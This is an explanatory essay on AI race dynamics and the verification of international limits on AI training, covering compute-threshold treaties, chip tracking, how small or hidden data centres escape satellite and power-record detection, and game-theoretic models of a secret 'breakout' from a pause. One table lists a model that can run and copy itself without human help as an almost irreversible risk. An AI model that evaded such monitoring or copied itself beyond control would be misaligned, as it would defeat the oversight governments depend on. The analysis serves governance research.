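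AI companies helped spread the idea of a race. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When California considered a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would let China take the lead. In its advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

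Transformer is tied to this debate through its main funder, which also paid for think tanks whose former staff worked on Biden's chip controls, as the article acknowledges. Companies use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. Talk of a race is clearly useful to those who want something from the government. That is a reason to distrust their evidence about China, just as it was a reason to distrust the scientists who warned Soviet leaders about American biological weapons, but it doesn't show that there is no race.

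Since the spring of 2026, the US government has sometimes slowed down US AI companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict who could use parts of it. These measures suggest that the government cares about more than speed, but they limited the use of finished models, so the companies could keep developing new ones.

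On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Those that train and run frontier models agreed to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also agreed to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors, and set up a board committee to oversee these measures. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

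The accord covers controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so it doesn't meet the request in "Pacing the Frontier". That petition has some support in Congress, including from Congressman Josh Gottheimer (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Auditors with access to all the leading companies could one day confirm that each had stopped a training run, but they would first need the authority to check, and Chinese companies would have to admit them too.

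### Is China running the same race?

In 2017 China's State Council alarmed Washington by announcing that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. China's more recent plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The country's main strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without giving one country permanent control of it.

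The government's actions fit these plans. By spring 2026 it had not gathered the country's computing power into a single project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) say they are pursuing AGI, but they have much less money. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

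None of this rules out a race. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy more chips. A government that now treats AI like electricity might change its policy if it came to see AI as a weapon. The evidence makes it less likely that China is already racing to superintelligence, but it is a poor guide to what China would do once building superintelligence became cheap.

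American talk of a race may be changing Chinese views. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

In the spring of 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, according to Transformer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. He had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. He could hold that view and still agree to share information about accidents or terrorists, but the view is hard to reconcile with a shared limit on development.

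### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can vary the risks of a race, which nobody can do with real companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as the heads of rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

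The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk for a player who had always chosen Unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair, and a player who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

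The table shows what each player can expect from a nine-round game and how often people chose Unsafe after the first round. Nine rounds is the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Expected units, both always Safe | Expected units, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two players lose nothing if both choose Unsafe. When it is 90%, they lose nearly nine tenths of what they could have earned, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Unsafe is tempting because a lead of half a step is enough to win. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player facing the 90% maximum can expect 59 units by also always choosing Safe, but about 99 by choosing Unsafe exactly once.

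Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. How cautious the players had been in an earlier gambling task didn't matter either. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. In one statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but were estimated to be less likely to choose it if they had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when the model left out each player's first move.

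If states copy their rivals in the same way, restraint by one side could encourage restraint by the other. But the players were anonymous, could not negotiate, and risked only a few pounds of their own earnings. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer they would have been without one.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People averaged 56%, but they differed from one another far more than any one model differed from game to game. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which fit the payoffs better than people's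 choices did.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. When Pham and colleagues described a company's head as a risk-taker rather than very cautious, the models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

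They also tried games with more players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues' model would usually predict that a race gets more dangerous as more parties join, but neither GPT model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. However, the payoffs for each round also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding players.

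## Why is a limit on AI harder to enforce as building gets cheaper?

Anthropic expects that it would pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, so someone has to be able to check that they have paused. Most detailed proposals would make this possible by limiting training compute. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, but the operations used in training are easy to count, and a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips.

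*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 100 times that limit, or 10^26 operations, and that better methods cut this to a third each year. After about 4.2 years, the training would fall within the limit, and a developer could build the dangerous model without breaking the rule.

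The table continues the example for another 4.2 years. It measures computing power in H100s, which are widely used Nvidia chips, and uses the draft's assumptions about their speed and 2025 price. The largest group of chips that the draft would leave unmonitored is 16 H100s.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed to finish in four months | Price of those chips | Time needed with 16 H100s |
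|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | $310 million | 200 years |
| 4.2 | 10^24 | 100 | $3.1 million | 2 years |
| 8.4 | 10^22 | 1 | $31,000 | 7 days |

To keep its hundredfold margin, the treaty would have to cut the limit to a third of its level every year. After 4.2 years it would ban runs above 10^22 operations, while the current draft lets anyone train a model below that size without asking. Inspectors would also have to watch much smaller groups of chips. More parties would have to join, because many universities and criminal groups that could not raise $310 million could raise $3.1 million.

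Choosing a different limit changes only when it fails. Other proposals would ban training above 10^25 or 10^27 operations. If the compute needed to train the dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year, a limit 1,000 times as high fails 6.3 years sooner, and in this example a limit of 10^27 would allow the model from the start. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that new methods save less compute in small training runs, that decline would slow as the requirement fell.

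### Small clusters are hard to find

To enforce a limit on AI, inspectors would have to stop the misuse of chips they already monitor, keep track of new chips and find hidden ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect finding hidden chips to get much harder as the compute needed to build AI falls. They expect the other two tasks to stay manageable, because inspectors can watch each known chip and only a few factories make new ones.

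A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test, it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

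Electricity records have the same problem. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. There were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the size of a site with 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power. In the example above, a site of this size can train the dangerous model in four months once 4.2 years have passed. Searching for hidden sites would therefore stop working at about the same time as the legal limit does.

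Sales records help, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. One per cent of a million chips, or 10,000, is enough for the first row of the table.

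The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it applies only if nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### What the draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an executive council in which each member has a veto. A technical body would do most of the work. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations.

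These limits are very low by current standards. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the draft allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 to leave some margin if methods kept improving.

The treaty would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, mainly to run existing models. The main text gives countries 120 days to gather all these chips, but according to an appendix, they would probably need until the second year to register the smallest groups. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

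Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This is the most practical part of the plan, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The council could also cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large groups of chips. Members could use sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

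Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch a path in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on AI, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with it, and start tracking chips.
2. They tell each other about their most consequential AI systems every year, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
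4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it.

Earlier arms control agreements also grew gradually, but in this case delay is a problem. Nothing limits training during the first three stages, and if they took four years, nearly all of the hundredfold margin in the example would be gone before the limit took effect.

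### Why the draft restricts research too

Scher and colleagues think limits on hardware would fail without limits on research. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model kept falling threefold a year, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train one. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 4.2 years in the example to 2.4, perhaps without warning. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. People learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests much more efficient methods are possible.

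The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into training one model across many scattered sites. Once the technical body prohibited a line of research, nobody would be allowed to fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling could continue.

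*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check whether others are obeying limits on AI research. The biggest difficulty is that research doesn't need many chips. An earlier MIRI study found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the computing power that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

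But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more compute to test them. Inspectors could review the code of every large training run for methods that nobody knew before the ban. This would make it hard to use a secret discovery in a monitored data centre, though not in a hidden one.

Scher relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Rewards might encourage some to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

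Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would stretch the 4.2 years in the example to 42. The delay would probably be shorter, because researchers today duplicate much of one another's work, so a tenth of them might make more than a tenth of the progress.

The guess also depends on AI research needing people. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only the models and some chips, and tracking researchers reveals much less. The ban would therefore work best if governments adopted it before companies finished automating AI research.

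### What inspectors could check today

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras with less than a year's preparation. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten's results support this advice, but tracking doesn't help with chips that disappeared before it began.

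Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is to divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would hinder training a large model across groups, which requires exchanging a lot of data, but would still allow the chips to answer questions in text, which requires very little. Inspectors could set this up with existing equipment and wouldn't need to see anyone's code. But the slow connections might also block legitimate uses such as generating video, and a change in how developers train models could make the method useless.

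Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work an operator claims its data centre has done and check whether the results match. They would need a separate data centre that both sides trusted with some of their most valuable secrets, and none exists yet.

Most other methods need new hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take two to four years to develop chips that report their own location. A secure processor sealed in a tamper-proof box with each AI chip could monitor the chip's work, but would take one to two years to develop and about another year to make and install. All of this hardware would need long testing, because the chips' owners might be governments willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

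Scher and Thiergart published their estimates in November 2024, and progress since then seems to have been slow. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance in building such controls into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones that treaties need most are still at the research stage. These include meters that count a chip's operations, proofs of what a training run did, and built-in off-switches.

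A treaty signed now would depend on inspectors with physical access to data centres, and on switching chips off where inspection wasn't enough. This makes verification possible sooner, but it requires a country to let a rival's officials into some of its most sensitive buildings.

### Training is easier to stop than a trained model

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He describes 15 ways, in four groups, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

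| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Chip owners defeat monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
| Limits on training | – | Developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Methods keep getting more efficient; a new kind of AI needs much less compute |
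| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone trains a dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can run and copy itself without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats to punish violators aren't credible | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries or war breaks out | – |

Once researchers around the world know a more efficient method, nobody can make them forget it. Most political obstacles, by contrast, can disappear if leaders change their minds, and governments could find some of their lost chips, though at great expense.

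A trained model is hard to get rid of. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open-weight models Barnett cites take up about one terabyte, which is less than the memory of the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are larger.

Even a developer that wanted to destroy a dangerous model would have trouble proving that it had done so. Training normally involves many copies of the model on different chips, and developers save intermediate versions. Somebody could have taken any of these, and Barnett knows of no way to prove that none survives. Other countries would have to assume that the model still existed.

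Governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training. They would need to monitor every group of chips large enough to run the model and work out what each was doing. If the developer had published the model, thousands of people might have copies. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model.

This may already be too late by Barnett's own definition. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a more dangerous one, even if it could do little harm by itself. Scher and colleagues didn't think any model could do this in August 2025. Davidson estimates that by October 2026, AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. If that counts as substantial help, a treaty signed today would have to require monitoring the use of existing models from the start, which Barnett hoped to avoid,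 as did MIRI in its draft.

### Objections to the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. But leaders who believed superintelligence was possible might also want it more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all kept building despite their own warnings.

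The draft also weakens its inspections by requiring the executive council to agree unanimously to any member's request to search a suspected secret site. Since the United States and China would both sit on the council, either could veto a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such a search, although no member has ever demanded one. A veto would arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep their own intelligence services, but a veto would not prove a violation.

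The economic cost of a halt would be very large. Companies could still sell access to existing models, but they couldn't train better general-purpose ones, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would miss out on useful AI, investors would lose money and the United States would give up its lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. People who think the chance is far lower, or that a halt would do little to reduce it, have good reason to disagree.

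Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They cite precedents such as the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, and the American controls on cryptography, which didn't stop strong encryption from spreading. The line between permitted and forbidden research would be hard to draw, because nobody can reliably predict what a discovery will lead to. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research, spy on people or persecute opponents.

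The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide who could train medium-sized models anywhere in the world, and countries that stayed outside couldn't buy AI chips from members. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be much worse. This reply is strong if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, but if AI turns out to be more like electricity and gives no one such an advantage, the treaty would concentrate power more than AI would.

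Others may find the treaty too weak because it leaves the world's chips intact. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 operations in about three hours. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, so that a violator would have to spend years building new ones, but decided that the benefits of running existing models were worth the risk.

### Is it worth acting early?

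Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. He isn't asking for a halt to AI now, but he thinks these steps would cost relatively little and would let governments impose one later if needed.

The case is strongest for tracking chips. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that it will want to halt AI within a few years, and a 20% chance that a halt would then succeed only with a chip register. The register is worth having if it costs less than 2% of what a successful halt would be worth. If the danger turns out to be small, the government can abolish the register and will have lost little.

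Some of Barnett's other proposals would have greater drawbacks. He suggests discouraging sales to small buyers and having them rent chips from large cloud companies, which would give those companies more control over who can use AI. Export controls on chipmaking equipment keep production concentrated for now, but they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain.

These measures would also preserve only part of the ability to restrain AI. Even with a perfect register of chips, methods would keep improving, a change Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Slowing that improvement would require the research restrictions in the MIRI draft, which would impose burdens immediately and might do so for decades. The same calculation applies to a research ban, but the ban would have to justify a much greater burden.

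The forecasts are too uncertain to show when a ban would become necessary. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much that the hundredfold margin might last one year or more than four, and nobody knows whether the margin is actually a hundredfold.

Companies are automating AI research, and open-weight models are within months of the frontier. Both make a limit harder to enforce each year that governments wait. These trends are more specific evidence for acting now than Barnett's argument, which is that governments should act early because there will be no clear sign that the last chance is approaching. That argument would have worked equally well ten years ago, so it can't show that now is the right time.

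Most of this research comes from people who want a halt. Barnett, Scher and Thiergart all wrote for MIRI, and Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, so their advice to act soon deserves some caution. Their doubts about verification are more persuasive because they weaken the case for the treaties these researchers support.

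## How long could a pause between two leading countries last?

If two countries agree to stop building more capable AI, each can safely keep its word only while it could still respond in time if the other cheated. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the time available to respond shrinks as computing power grows. In the main example, the agreement holds for about 19 months. Gan offers the calculation as a test for Plan A, a proposal that includes a five-year pause.

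### What Plan A proposes

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The plan describes, year by year, how the US and Chinese governments might avoid a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict that governments will follow it. In its scenario, an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029. Companies keep improving their models, but only up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. Development stops in 2035, when the best models match top human experts, and restarts in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

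Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. During the pause, AI systems in guarded data centres, as able as the best human scientists, research how to make superintelligence safe.

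Alexander gives several reasons why the pause can't go on indefinitely. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips might also give a cheating country a decisive advantage, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than ten years. And training keeps getting cheaper, so a university might eventually be able to build a dangerous model with its own equipment.

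Others doubt that the two governments would sign. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A appeals to China because it lets Chinese companies catch up, and that this is the term the US is most likely to refuse. In Friedman's view, China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan mainly lets each side see what the other is doing, and leaves the limits to whoever has more bargaining power. Gan assumes that these problems can be solved and asks whether either side would then keep the agreement.

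### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

Suppose the leader stops when the follower is six months behind, meaning the follower is where the leader was six months earlier. Gan's model uses twelve months for the follower to catch up, rather than the six one might expect.

The difference comes from diffusion, the spread of methods and know-how from the leader to others. In the model, the follower advances at a speed of *a* + δ*G*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the remaining gap, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. As the follower approaches a halted leader, it has less left to copy, and eventually it advances only through its own research.

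If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio *u* compares the progress the follower gets from diffusion with the progress it makes by itself. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader before the halt had a raw lead to make up of G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing one time by the other gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

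which is close to 1 if the follower does nearly everything itself and rises as it copies more. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve, and works backwards to find how much diffusion these figures imply:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time | *u* | Share of the gap closed each month | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
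| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 24% | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 13% | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 7% | 58% |

With a six-month lead, the follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six, as its speed falls to about a fifth of what it was. The twelve-month total is an assumption, however, and it implies that the follower relies heavily on diffusion. If Chinese companies do more of their own research than this implies, they would catch up sooner.

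In Gan's full model, research speeds up as compute grows and as AI gets better at research. The model covers the same period as Gan's model of competing companies, a period that takes 18 months at full speed and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the full model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap between leader and follower each month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress.

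### What one country can do alone

A leader can slow down rather than halt completely, and it stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's model, this takes only about 0.86% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But a leader that barely stays ahead has almost no time to react if something goes wrong.

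Because the follower relies heavily on diffusion, slowing the leader also slows the follower. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this to argue for regulating American companies before any deal with China, since Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil or steal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 a company should use at most 15% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and want governments to use that year to put something like Plan A in place.

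The kind of slowdown matters a great deal if the follower keeps racing. The AI Futures Project would ideally cap the risk each company may take, which would slow companies most when their models were most dangerous. In Gan's model this backfires, because the follower draws level just when both countries have very dangerous systems:

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of a global catastrophe |
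|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |

The leader could also try to lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up. Halving diffusion, for instance through better protection against theft and distillation, adds 2.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Neither would let the leader pause alone for several years.

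A pause requires both countries to stop developing AI. If both continue safety research during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27% after 12 months, 7% after 24 and 2.3% after 36. These figures depend on the large assumption that the first country to finish its system also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the second country still finishes its own system, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

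### Why the time to respond shrinks

During the pause, neither country trains more capable models, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower secretly restarts (a "breakout"), the leader has to discover this and restart too before the follower overtakes it. The time available, which Gan calls the "response window", is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

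But the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats immediately needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74. Because diffusion doesn't speed up with compute, catch-up time falls only to about half its initial length in two years. It would fall to about a quarter if the follower relied only on its own research.

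This is the access effect without the performance effect. The leader has agreed not to use its new chips to move ahead, while the same growth in compute makes the level where it stopped easier to reach. Inspectors who always found a breakout within ten months would protect the leader at the start of the pause but would be too late after a year. Gan counts only the growth of compute, so the window would shrink faster if researchers also found ways to train models with less compute during the pause.

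### What would deter a secret restart?

Gan describes the choice as a game between two governments. Surviving is worth 1 to each, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The two split control equally unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and the other payoffs follow in the same way:

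| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring can change this. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret project. The chance that they discover it at least once within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the cheater also ends up with 1.0. A country has no reason to cheat if

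3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.0319. At that rate inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a secret project, and would catch it in time only 32% of the time. This is enough because the cheater risks losing 1.5 in order to gain 0.7.

Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27*m*. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than *m* = 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. At that level, the window has to be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months long, because with a shorter window the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

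| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After two years, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would prefer racing, valued at 1.0, to paying for the inspections.

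### What would make the agreement last longer?

Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

| Change to the main example | Month in which cooperation ends |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
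| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | It never starts |

With monitoring at half the cost, Gan stops counting at month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause because too little time is left for a breakout to succeed.

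Shared safety research helps a pause last longer because it makes restraint safer without making cheating safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the remaining risk by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the shortest workable window from 6.89 months to 5.44. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the agreement would still last longer if this raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

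An agreement between closely matched countries is harder to keep. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. It makes up a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let such an agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would end after about five months. If the two countries are exactly level, a secret restart puts the cheater ahead at once, and the main question is how large a lead must be to be decisive.

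This is a problem for Plan A, which makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies reach the frontier before the pause begins. By 2035 the rivals would be much more alike than Gan's leader and follower. Even if a breakout against an equal rival had to cover the whole 18 months of progress to be decisive, cooperation would end after 22.8 months, while Plan A needs it to last 60 months.

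### How much weight can the model bear?

The 18.9-month figure depends on assumed inputs and is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and simply chose the cost of monitoring. The AI Futures Project offered several of the other figures, such as the 18 months and a 75% risk at full speed, "for the sake of example". Gan also starts the pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A starts it when AI matches top human experts. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds in all of Gan's variations whenever compute grows while the frontier does not advance.

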